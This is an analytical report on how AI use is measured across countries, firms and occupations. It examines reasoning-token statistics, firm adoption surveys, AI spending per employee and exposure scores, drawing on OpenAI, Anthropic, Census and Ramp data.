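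Differences in jobs can't fully explain the gap, because much AI use has nothing to do with work. In February 2026, 42% of conversations on Claude's website were personal and 12% were coursework. According to Nam, Microsoft found that people in the South use AI more for learning and developing skills, while those in the North more often use it for shopping, searching for information and feedback. A farmer's daughter studying for an exam could use a chatbot whatever share of her country's workers have white-collar jobs. If she doesn't, the likelier reasons are her phone, her connection, her language or not knowing that it could help.

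The clearest test would compare people in the same occupation in different countries. If programmers in Lagos use AI as much as programmers in Boston, Nigeria's low average mostly reflects how few programmers it has. If they use it half as much, they probably face a barrier that programmers in Boston don't. An even better test would remove one barrier at a time, for example by giving some programmers in Lagos a paid subscription and comparing them with colleagues on the free plan.

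## Who uses the most capable models and features

A programmer in Lagos who switched from a free to a paid plan might benefit greatly from the stronger models, but Nigeria's adoption rate would not change. Measures of depth are meant to capture how much people use the strongest models, reasoning and tools. Nearly all the evidence on depth comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

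The two companies have used at least five measures of depth, and each can rise for other reasons.

| Measure | Users covered | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens per user | ChatGPT Plus subscribers | Sending more messages |
| Use of tools such as data analysis | ChatGPT Plus subscribers | A job with many spreadsheets |
| Share of conversations with the strongest models | Claude users | More paying users in the sample |
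| Tokens per conversation | Claude users, for work only | Long documents |
| Length of the tasks people delegate | Codex users | Wrong estimates of how long a person would need |

Task length matters more now that people give agents longer jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) studied Codex users in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users giving Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold over that period. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Counts of reasoning tokens in the ChatGPT chat window do not include this work.

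Anthropic (2026) also has Claude read anonymised conversations and answer set questions about them, such as how complex the task was and how much autonomy the user gave the model. These ratings measure depth more directly than token counts do, but they depend on Claude's judgement of its own conversations.

### Subscribers on the same plan

In a January 2026 study, OpenAI compared reasoning token use only among Plus subscribers, who all had access to the same reasoning models and tools. The subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. By comparison, US household income at the 95th percentile is about four times the median.

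Heavy users generated almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message as typical users. That explains only part of the gap in total reasoning tokens, so they must also have sent more than twice as many messages. For example, if the median subscriber sends 100 messages a month with 1,000 reasoning tokens each, a heavy user sends about 240 with 2,900 each.

Everyone had the same plan, so price and permission can't explain the gap. The remaining explanations are differences in what people need, what they know how to do and how much they like working with a chatbot, and token counts don't distinguish between these. OpenAI treats the gap as a sign that typical users are missing out, but that is true only if those users have harder work to give the model.

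The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens in ChatGPT as the median Plus subscriber, not counting Codex or the API. Comparing an average with a median exaggerates the difference, because a few very heavy users pull an average up. If reasoning tokens follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for incomes and similar data, the sevenfold gap implies that the average subscriber uses about twice as many as the median one. The average OpenAI employee would then use seven or eight times as many as the average subscriber.

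Some people have not tried the tools available to them. Among people who use ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

### Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam

OpenAI also compared Plus subscribers in the 70 or so countries with the most ChatGPT users. Subscribers in leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens on average as those in lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many far richer countries.

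The most likely explanation is that very few people in these countries pay for Plus, and those who do have an unusually strong reason to. Based on 2023 World Bank income figures, a year of Plus costs about 16% of an average income in Pakistan and about 6% in Vietnam and Morocco, compared with 0.3% in the United States. An American may subscribe for help with holiday plans and keep the subscription despite rarely using it, but someone who spends a sixth of an average income on a chatbot probably earns money with it or is studying for something important.

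To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose that in both a rich country, C, and a poor one, D, a heavy user generates 60,000 reasoning tokens a month and a light user 10,000. The countries differ only in who subscribes.

| Per million adults | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who subscribe | 5,000 | 700 |
| Light users who subscribe | 45,000 | 300 |
| All subscribers | 50,000 | 1,000 |
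| Reasoning tokens per subscriber | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| Reasoning tokens per adult | 750 | 45 |

D leads C by three to one in tokens per subscriber, the same gap that OpenAI found between leading and lagging countries. But C has seven times as many heavy users and generates about 17 times as many reasoning tokens per adult. If every light user in C cancelled, its average would quadruple to 60,000 tokens per subscriber, although the country would be using less AI. Comparing the same share of adults in each country would be fairer. The heaviest 1,000 subscribers per million adults average 60,000 tokens in C and 45,000 in D.

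Pro, the most expensive plan, may distort the ranking further. An American programmer who reaches the limits of Plus can move to Pro, which removes them from OpenAI's sample. At $200 a month, Pro costs more than one and a half times the average monthly income in Pakistan, so a heavy user there is more likely to stay on Plus and raise the national average. Sharing would have a similar effect, since three people who split one subscription look like a single user with three times the normal use.

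In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026), who heads OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote that the gap between countries "isn't driven by income alone". He is right that rich countries don't automatically score higher. But OpenAI itself had cautioned about who pays for Plus in poorer countries, and low income could explain Pakistan's high score by leaving only the keenest users in the sample.

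Singapore, a rich country, leads in OpenAI's figures on coding, which include everyone with an account, not just Plus subscribers. People there sent more than three times as many coding messages each as the average user in a typical country. Coding messages are a different measure from reasoning tokens, so this doesn't prove that the subscription price affects who is in the Plus sample, but it is what one would expect if it did. Vietnam and Pakistan rank near the top for agentic tools, but that comparison, like the one for reasoning tokens, covers only Plus subscribers. Leading countries used the most advanced tools two to four times as much per person as the median country, while use of voice, image generation and search was more evenly spread.

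The ranking shows that Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have people who use reasoning models as heavily as anyone. Skills training would do little for these users, but cheaper access to stronger models might help them a lot. The ranking gives almost no information about the rest of the population, so a minister who read it as proof that Pakistan had overtaken Germany in AI could easily cut a programme that most Pakistanis still need.

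### Early adopters in poorer countries

Factors other than price also produce unusual groups of users. Daepp and Slaughter studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which was free, between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users in each of 227 countries and territories, left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, and used a language model to sort 686,722 conversations by purpose.

Schoolwork was the most common main purpose in two-thirds of countries. It was more common in poorer countries, with a rank correlation with GDP per head of −0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1. Paid work was also more common in poorer countries (−0.38), while leisure was more common in richer ones (0.69).

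Usage in poorer countries was therefore more purposeful, even without a price to filter people out, possibly because only people with a pressing use for a chatbot had found it by 2024. Anthropic gives the same explanation for Claude, which is sometimes used for more complex tasks in poorer countries. The earliest users tend to have technical, valuable tasks, and they still dominate where few others have joined. Across all countries, 44% of the newest users' conversations in February 2026 were personal, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier.

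If this is right, a poor country's average depth should fall as adoption spreads, and the fall would be good news. A government that targeted average depth would have a reason to discourage beginners.

However, purposeful use isn't always deep use. Homework is among the tasks for which people least often choose Claude's strongest models. It can still use many reasoning tokens, because a model may reason at length about a maths problem that it could solve with fewer.

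### India and its ten largest user cities

India is a real example of the same contrast between subscribers and the population. Free Press Journal's *India Joins World's Most Advanced AI Markets* (2026) reports that India is among the top five countries for reasoning tokens per Plus subscriber. According to Zinnov, a consultancy that studied Indian adoption with OpenAI, India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any country except the United States but ranks 76th of 118 for use per person.

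OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) found that Plus and Pro subscribers in India used data analysis about four times as much as the global median, and Codex about three times as much. It concluded that these subscribers had already closed much of the gap between what ChatGPT can do and what people do with it. That may well be true of them, but they are a particularly select group. From November 2025, Indians could get a year of the cheaper Go plan free, so people who still paid ₹1,999 a month for Plus probably wanted its reasoning models and tools badly.

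Use within India is also very concentrated. Ten cities have nearly half of the country's users but less than 10% of its population, according to OpenAI data reported by Business Today. If those shares were exactly half and a tenth, a resident of those cities would be nine times as likely to use AI as someone elsewhere (0.5/0.1 divided by 0.5/0.9). OpenAI calculates that use is about three times as concentrated in India as in the United States, the UK, Brazil or Germany.

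The gaps in advanced use are even wider. People in leading cities used data analysis up to 30 times as much as those in lagging regions, developer tools nine times as much and coding four times as much. If these figures are per resident, much of each gap comes from the difference in adoption, and the gap per user is far smaller. Coding use was highest in Telangana and Karnataka, home to the software centres of Hyderabad and Bengaluru, so the kind of work available probably explains a good deal too.

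These figures may overstate the concentration if OpenAI locates people by IP address. Mobile networks often route traffic through large cities, so a student in a small town in Karnataka could be counted in Bengaluru.

Outlook Business' *OpenAI Codex adoption surges in India* reported in May that weekly Codex users in India had grown 27-fold since the start of 2026, and that more than a quarter of requests were not for coding. India was among the top five countries for Codex adoption but only in the top ten for engagement. This could be an early sign that less specialised users are joining.

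### The strongest Claude models, by task and wage

Until Fable 5 arrived in June 2026, Opus was the most capable class of model that Anthropic sold to the public. Anthropic found that in February 2026, paying users of the Claude website used Opus for 51% of conversations overall, 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. They had to switch to Opus themselves, since the default was the mid-sized model, Sonnet.

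The differences look larger when the sample includes free users, who don't get Opus. In that sample, Opus handled 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks. Part of the larger gap comes from comparing narrower occupations than the categories above, but people with coding tasks are probably also more likely to pay. For every extra $10 in the hourly wage of the occupation that normally does a task, the share going to Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on the website and 2.8 points through the API. Developers on the API pay for every token, so they have more reason to save the expensive model for valuable work.

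Use of the most capable models and features depends more on the product than on the task. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that Opus handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. This is partly because the chat sample includes free users. But even when the model was Sonnet in both cases, people gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. To produce a blog post, the median chat or Cowork user went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the median Claude Code user wrote one prompt. Access to Opus in chat therefore doesn't give someone everything a Claude Code user gets from it.

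Work conversations also use more tokens when they involve better-paid tasks. Anthropic matches each conversation to the occupation that usually does that kind of task, which may not be the user's own occupation. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third. They had 1.53 times as many turns and 1.34 times as much output from Claude per turn, which together account for almost all of the difference (1.53 × 1.34 = 2.05). People turned on extended thinking, Claude's reasoning mode, nearly as often in the worst-paid group's conversations (31%) as in the best-paid group's (34%).

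About 44% of the link between wages and token use comes from what people ask Claude to make. A conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median.

Firms are also sending more of their work to the strongest models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examined users of its business plans as it released three new families of models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), requests to frontier models per active user grew 3.5-fold between April and November, while all requests grew 1.4-fold, so frontier models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold. Engineers and IT staff used these models more than administrators and salespeople did, but the differences between departments can be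 modest. The share of messages sent to frontier models was 1.18 times as large for the average user in a research department as for the average business user.

### Whether more reasoning is worth more

OpenAI argues that depth of use is worth measuring because deeper use saves time. It cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Revealed Who's Actually Winning at AI* reports that workers who saved more than 10 hours a week used eight times as much "AI intelligence" as those who saved none.

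The workers estimated their own time savings, and it is unclear whether heavier use caused them. A data analyst whose work suits AI will use it more and save more time. A receptionist with little such work might save no time even by using eight times as many tokens. Osborne goes further and writes that the differences between countries already produce real productivity gains. The January study can't support that claim because it measured tokens, tasks and tools in each country, not economic output.

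heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes a similar objection to the 19% of Enterprise users who had never tried data analysis. Some of them may have no data to analyse.

Short answers can be valuable too. Pharmacists earn $68 an hour and statistical assistants $24, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. A pharmacist who asks whether two drugs are safe together needs a correct answer, which may be one sentence long. Token counts reflect how much computation an answer took, which is a reasonable guide to its value only when the tasks are alike, as when two programmers fix similar bugs.

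### Companies that measure what they sell

OpenAI and Anthropic both make money when people use more tokens or move to more expensive plans, and both publish research that treats heavier use as progress. heise points out that OpenAI would benefit most from the extra use it recommends. OpenAI's January study also promotes the programme through which the company sells governments a remedy for the gap the study describes.

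This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and OpenAI published the caveat that most weakens its own country ranking. The bias is more likely to be in which figures the companies choose and what they call them. The term "capability overhang" suggests that the typical user is falling short, but the same data could equally describe a typical user with modest needs.

Each company also has data only on its own customers. If Indonesian programmers did their difficult work in Claude Code and used ChatGPT for emails, Indonesian use would look basic in OpenAI's data and advanced in Anthropic's.

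Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that analyses published by AI labs often answer the labs' own questions. It ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude use. The groups had to trust Anthropic's data collection, but they analysed the aggregate results independently. With similar access to OpenAI's data, researchers could test the Pakistan result directly by counting heavy users per million adults in each country.

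## Use and spending across firms

Many people use the strongest models at work, where their employer decides what to buy and who may use it. Published figures for how many firms use AI differ several-fold. The Census Bureau estimated that 18% of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, while a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives put the share at 78%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports use at 88% of surveyed organisations. These differences come mostly from what each source counts as use, which firms it covers, and whether it gives larger firms more weight.

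### Four ways to count a firm

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers 1.2 million businesses, each of which answers once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Eurostat asks firms with at least 10 workers whether they use any of several AI technologies, such as text generation or image recognition. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, counts how many of its customers pay for AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues 2026) asks senior executives in four countries the same questions.

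The Census figure in the table comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and the Ramp figure comes from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026).

| Source | A firm counts if | Firms covered | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | It reports using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | US businesses with employees | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
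| Eurostat | It reports using at least one AI technology on a list | EU firms with 10 or more workers | 20.0% (2025) |
| Ramp AI Index | It paid for AI through Ramp | More than 70,000 US customers of Ramp | 56.8% (October 2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | An executive reports that it currently uses at least one AI technology on a list | Nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% (November 2025 to January 2026) |

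The Census Bureau has changed its question about business AI use twice in a year. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", so a furniture maker that wrote its advertisements with ChatGPT could answer no. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the national rate jumped from about 10% to about 18%. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the rate went from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026. Large firms have more departments, such as marketing and legal, whose AI use the old question could miss. A chart that joined the two series would show a sudden increase that mostly reflects the new wording.

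On 19 October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with an executive order. The question includes a note that the term used to be AI, but some business owners may still hesitate to report using "super intelligence". The 24.6% figure predates this change.

Ramp's figure is more than twice the Census figure for almost the same weeks. It should be lower, because Ramp's data misses free tools and AI features inside other software (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026). Either Ramp's customers are unusual or Census respondents overlook a lot of use, and probably both. Firms that choose a software company to manage their card payments are likely to be keener on new technology than the average firm.

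The executives report the highest rate partly because their list of technologies includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing. A factory that uses robots but no chatbot could therefore count as using AI. On average, 41% of the firms used language models to generate text, which is closer to what most people now mean by using AI. Other surveys may undercount AI use. EIG, an American think tank, points out that some workers use software with AI inside it without knowing (EIG 2026).

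The date of the survey also matters. In the UK, the only one of the four countries with an earlier round of the survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in about nine months.

### One large firm and nine small ones

Suppose an economy has ten firms, one with 910 employees and nine with 10 each, for a total of 1,000 workers. The large firm and one small firm use AI. In the large firm only the 40 people in marketing use it, and in the small firm everyone does.

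- Share of firms that use AI: 2 ÷ 10 = 20%.
- Share weighted by employment: (910 + 10) ÷ 1,000 = 92%.
- Share of workers who use AI: (40 + 10) ÷ 1,000 = 5%.

Counting firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a supermarket chain. Weighting by employment measures how many people work for a firm that uses AI somewhere, which can be far more than the number who use it themselves. If only the chain's marketing department uses AI, all of the chain's employees are still counted.

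Weighting firms by employment makes a large difference to measured AI use. In a Census survey that began in November 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Firms that used AI therefore had about twice as many employees on average as firms that didn't. In 2017 the two figures were just under 6% and just over 18%, according to *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024), so AI users were then more than three times as large as other firms on average. The definitions of AI differed, but AI seems to have spread towards smaller firms.

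Yotzov and colleagues weight their results by employment in every country except Australia, so their 78% for the United States should be compared with the employment-weighted Census figure of 32% rather than with 18%. Weighting accounts for 14 points of the 60-point gap between the two surveys. The rest must come from differences in the wording, the sample and who answers.

The 69% average for the four countries has a different problem because it weights each country by its number of responses. According to the Bank of England, the German survey covers about 2,700 firms and the American one about 1,100. Weighting by workforce instead would raise the average to about 74%.

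### Size, industry and country

The Census Bureau's rates by size, averaged over six surveys up to early October 2026, show the largest firms well ahead:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Firms with fewer than five employees report slightly more AI use than those with 5 to 19. In a business run by an owner and one assistant, the owner's use of ChatGPT is probably enough for the firm to report that it uses AI.

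Large firms should be much further ahead than this. If 2% of workers everywhere used AI, independently of each other, about 10% of five-person firms would have at least one user, compared with more than 99% of 250-person firms. But *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives a survey estimate that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. Nearly every firm with 250 employees must therefore have some users, yet six in ten answer no when asked whether they use AI. The people completing the form are probably reporting only official use, or don't know what their colleagues do.

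In the UK, Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use is also higher at firms with higher productivity and pay, and lower at firms with older directors. Among otherwise similar firms, those with ten times as many employees were about 11 percentage points more likely to use AI, and those whose directors were ten years older on average were about 6 points less likely.

Industry matters more than size in Ramp's data, with information companies first, finance close behind, and construction and hospitality last. The order is similar in Britain, where 87% of firms in professional and scientific services use AI, compared with 58% in accommodation and food. Even in information, professional services and finance, the sectors with the most use, the Census Bureau finds that only 50% to 60% of very large American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26.

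Comparisons between countries need to use the same survey. Among executives, the rate was 78% in the United States, 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia, though Australia's lower rate may partly reflect the missing employment weights. Rates varied far more within the EU. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with about 5% of Romanian firms. Across the EU, the rate was 55% for firms with 250 or more workers and 17% for those with fewer than 50. None of the four sources covers Africa or Latin America, so they can't be used to compare, for example, Nigerian and Danish banks.

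### Little effect on jobs or productivity so far

More than 90% of the executives reported that AI had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee. To calculate averages, Yotzov and colleagues gave each answer a value, such as 2.5% for a small increase and 7.5% for a large one. The resulting averages were a 0.29% increase in productivity from AI and no change in employment. Tabarrok reports similar Census Bureau results on jobs, with 95.7% of respondents seeing no change in the previous six months, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

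Light use is one likely reason. The executives themselves used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28% did not use it at all. They also gave their answers by January 2026, before most of that year's growth in the use of agents. Experiments have found larger gains on particular tasks, but a firm's sales depend on much more than those tasks.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Executives at US firms expected a 1.2% cut in employment, while US employees expected a 0.5% increase at their own firms.

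Firms have been good at predicting their own use of AI over a few months. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% planned at the start of 2025 to use it within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. Predicting its effects is harder. Yotzov and colleagues note that firms whose executives expected 10 points more sales growth than others grew about 5 points more. These sales forecasts are informative, but they looked one year ahead, not three as the AI forecasts do, and they concerned a business the firms knew well.

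Effects appear larger in Ramp's data. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that, in a sample of more than 21,000 American firms, employment grew by 10% at those that adopted AI. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* reports that the top quarter of AI spenders more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while firms that spent nothing on AI grew by 15%. The two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT.

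Growing firms hire people and buy software at the same time, so a link between AI spending and growth doesn't show which caused the other. The similar growth before 2022 makes it less likely that the firms that spent on AI were simply better, but a boom in technology start-ups after 2022 would produce the same pattern. The executives' answers could also be right, since a chief executive whose firm doubled its sales with a popular new product would have no reason to credit AI.

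### Spending per employee

In June 2026 Ramp started publishing how much firms spend on AI per employee. The earlier figures in the table come from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*

| Monthly AI spending per employee | Published in June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of firms | $7,449 | $10,200 |
| Top 10% of firms | $611 | $801 |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 |

In October the top 1% of firms spent 625 times as much per employee as the median firm, down slightly from 655 times in June. The gap in monthly spending still grew by more than $2,700 per employee. The median firm's $16.32 per employee would buy a $100 plan for about one employee in six. Even the biggest spenders need approval to use restricted models such as Claude Mythos.

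Some of the spending at the highest-spending firms has little to do with employees' own use of AI. According to TechInformed, Ramp counts API tokens and rented computing power as well as subscriptions. A start-up with 20 staff that sells an AI tutor to a million students would pay for every answer the tutor gives, so its spending per employee would be very high even if the staff never used a chatbot.

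Averages are a poor guide to the typical firm when spending is this unequal. If all firms were the same size, the top 1% alone would add about $102 to average monthly spending per employee (1% of $10,200), more than six times what the median firm spends. A survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026) found that US firms spent an employment-weighted average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. The 2026 figure is $172 a month, more than ten times Ramp's median, though the Atlanta survey may also count more kinds of AI investment than Ramp does. A small manufacturer that used $172 as a benchmark could wrongly conclude that it was far behind its competitors.

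Spending is also concentrated in a few kinds of work. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of Ramp customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

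Spending is a misleading measure of use when prices change. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, firms paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens at the end of the summer, down from $1.15 in March. A firm that used 50% more tokens at the lower price would have spent 11% less. Some firms told Ramp they had set cheaper models as the default for all their staff. Frontier models accounted for 45% of tokens at that time and almost 70% of spending in October, because they cost more per token.

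The figure for the top 1% covers only about 700 firms and can change quickly. It fell from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August, then rose to more than 40% above its August level by October. Ramp suggested that engineers' summer holidays might explain part of the fall.

### What firms do with licences and the API

OpenAI compares leading and typical firms by messages rather than money. In its data on enterprise customers from late 2025, firms at the 95th percentile sent about twice as many messages per licence as the median firm, and about seven times as many to custom versions of ChatGPT that firms build for recurring tasks. The twofold gap is far smaller than Ramp's 600-fold gap in spending, but a count of chat messages would largely miss heavy use through software. People can type only so many messages in a day, while agents and other software can use tokens around the clock.

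Many employees who have a licence for the strongest features don't use them. OpenAI reported that 14% of monthly ChatGPT Enterprise users had never tried reasoning, but this figure leaves out licence holders who don't log in. If a firm buys 1,000 licences and 700 people use theirs in a given month, 14% of those users, or 98 people, would never have tried reasoning. If the 300 who didn't log in have never tried it either, the total rises to 398, or about 40% of licences.

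Appel and colleagues at Anthropic studied firms that build Claude into their own software through its API. They found that 77% of this use was automation, in which Claude completes a task with little human involvement, compared with about 50% on the Claude website. The tasks that firms ran most often tended to be more expensive, which suggests that price mattered less to them than whether Claude could do the work.

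This evidence covers only firms that were already paying Anthropic directly in the summer of 2025. It excludes, for example, a clinic in Lagos that found the API too expensive, so weak price sensitivity among customers doesn't mean that price is unimportant to everyone else. Customers may also have become more sensitive to price since then, as the switch to cheaper default models suggests.

### Why some licences go unused

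Appel and colleagues also found that firms may have difficulty giving Claude the information it needs for complex work. Suppose an insurer wants a model to draft replies to claims. The model needs the customer's policy, the claim, photographs of the damage and any earlier letters. If these are on paper or in systems that don't share data, an employee has to gather them for each claim, and may decide it is quicker to write the reply without the model. A stronger model would not help until the insurer had organised its records.

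Software is another obstacle to using AI. Chatbots work well for occasional questions, but an insurer that handles thousands of claims needs a program that retrieves the documents, calls the model and puts the draft where staff already work. Few insurers could match Ramp, which has the engineers to build such tools. According to 虎嗅网's *硅谷大厂，员工人均月花5万养AI* (2026), 99.5% of Ramp's team use AI tools, and more than 800 people created over 1,500 applications on its internal platform in six weeks.

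Managers have to decide who checks AI drafts, who is responsible for mistakes, and what staff should do with the time they save. The Bank of England's *How will increasing business use of artificial intelligence affect UK labour demand?* (2024) found that many companies were still preparing their data and IT systems, and that in some cases people had to check the AI's output. If an employee spends ten minutes checking a letter that would take fifteen minutes to write without AI, using AI saves at most five minutes.

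These obstacles help explain why firms that use AI often use it narrowly. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions. The same obstacles may also explain part of the link between AI use and productivity in the UK, since well-run firms with good records find it easier to use AI and were already more productive.

### A company that bans AI

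Many people use AI for work at firms that don't report using it. In late 2025, firms that reported using AI employed 32% of workers in the Census data, while about 41% of workers in a separate survey used generative AI for work. Even if every employee of an AI-using firm used it, workers at other firms would have to account for 9 of the 41 points. If only half of those employees used it, workers at other firms would have to account for 25. These numbers are rough because the two surveys cover somewhat different groups of workers.

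Suppose insurer A bans AI, but 150 of its 500 employees use personal chatbot accounts for work. Insurer B buys 500 licences at $20 a month each, but only 20 people use them.

| Measure | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Census question | Probably no | Yes |
| Ramp AI Index, if a customer | No | Yes |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | $0 | $20 |
| Share of workers who use AI | 30% | 4% |

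B counts as the adopter on every firm-level measure, and its spending per employee is above Ramp's median, but A has more than seven times as many users as B. Kharazian believes that Ramp's index probably underestimates adoption because some staff use their own accounts, as at A, and some firms rely on free tools.

Insurer A still lacks access to frontier AI as a company. Its employees have access as individuals, many of them probably on free plans without the strongest models. They can ask for help with the wording of a letter, but would break the rules by pasting in a customer's claim. The company can't connect a model to its records, check how staff use AI or train them openly. Some work may get done faster, but colleagues can't learn from staff who hide how they did it.

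The ban may be sensible if the insurer holds medical records and has no contract with an AI company that protects them. If the insurer later signed such a contract and bought licences for the same 150 people, every survey of firms would count it as a new adopter, although no more people would be using AI than before. Some of the growth in firm adoption since 2023 may have happened this way.

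## Use across occupations and workers

Within one insurer, claims handlers may use AI all day while receptionists never use it. Figures for whole firms don't show such differences, so some researchers sort chatbot conversations by the kind of work involved, and others ask workers directly. The results often differ, mainly because a conversation about a kind of work may come from someone who doesn't do that work for a living.

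### Matching conversations to occupations

AI companies rarely know a user's job, so Anthropic and Microsoft rely on O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that divides about 1,000 occupations into about 19,000 tasks. Anthropic's classifier matches each conversation to one task, and each task belongs to one occupation. A request to change a computer program therefore counts towards software developers, even if it comes from a dentist.

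Suppose a hotel manager has ten conversations with Claude in a week: six to polish emails, three to fix spreadsheet formulas and one to plan the staff budget. Only the budget conversation would count as management, and the other nine would probably count towards clerical or technical occupations.

In a 2026 survey, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to a sample of the sessions each had in May and June. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers may have used Claude less than other respondents, but Anthropic thinks they mostly use it for work other than managing. Many respondents named management as something AI can't do.

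The classifier also assigns occupations to conversations unrelated to work. For example, it can count a student's request for help with coursework as teaching. In February 2026, it matched 93% of a sample of one million conversations to an occupational task, although only 46% were for work.

Across its samples, Anthropic found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs. The people using Claude may not hold those jobs, and the figure doesn't measure how many workers use Claude or how much of their work they do with it.

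### Exposure and observed use

Anthropic combined exposure scores with its own usage data in a measure that it calls observed exposure. It starts from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether a language model could at least double the speed of each O*NET task. A feasible task counts as covered if it appears often enough in work-related Claude use. Tasks that people hand over to Claude completely get full weight, and tasks that they do together with Claude get half:

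observed exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × weight)

Suppose clerks spend 40% of the week on data entry, which Claude users automate; 20% on letters, which Claude users write with its help; and 40% on filing paper. The occupation scores 50% (0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5).

Actual use lags well behind potential use even in the occupations that use Claude most. Language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, according to the 2023 ratings, but observed exposure was only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers scored 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero.

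Some of the gap comes from obstacles unrelated to the model's ability. For example, Anthropic had never seen Claude authorise prescription refills, although a language model could speed up that task. The law may require a person to do it, or the pharmacy's software may not connect to Claude. People may also do such work with ChatGPT, which Anthropic's data doesn't cover.

Despite its name, observed exposure measures use, and it describes tasks rather than workers. The 75% score for programmers could, in principle, come from a minority who use Claude for most of their work.

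Respondents to Anthropic's survey said AI could do a larger share of their work than observed exposure suggests. Respondents in rich countries estimated a share about 10 percentage points lower than those in poorer countries did, although national exposure scores are higher in rich countries. One possible reason is that the same occupation involves more routine work in poorer countries, for example bookkeeping in Nairobi compared with Zurich.

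### Microsoft's study of Copilot

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They matched each conversation to all relevant entries on a list of 332 work activities shared across occupations, once for the user's goal and once for the AI's action. If someone asks how to repair a boiler, the user's goal is repairing equipment and the AI's action is teaching. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

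Tomlinson and colleagues then gave each occupation an applicability score:

applicability = sum over activities of (importance to the occupation × completion rate × scope)

The completion rate is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task. Scope is the share in which Copilot could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. If an activity makes up 60% of an occupation by importance and has a completion rate of 80% and a scope of 50%, it adds 0.24 to the occupation's score. Activities that account for less than 0.05% of use add nothing.

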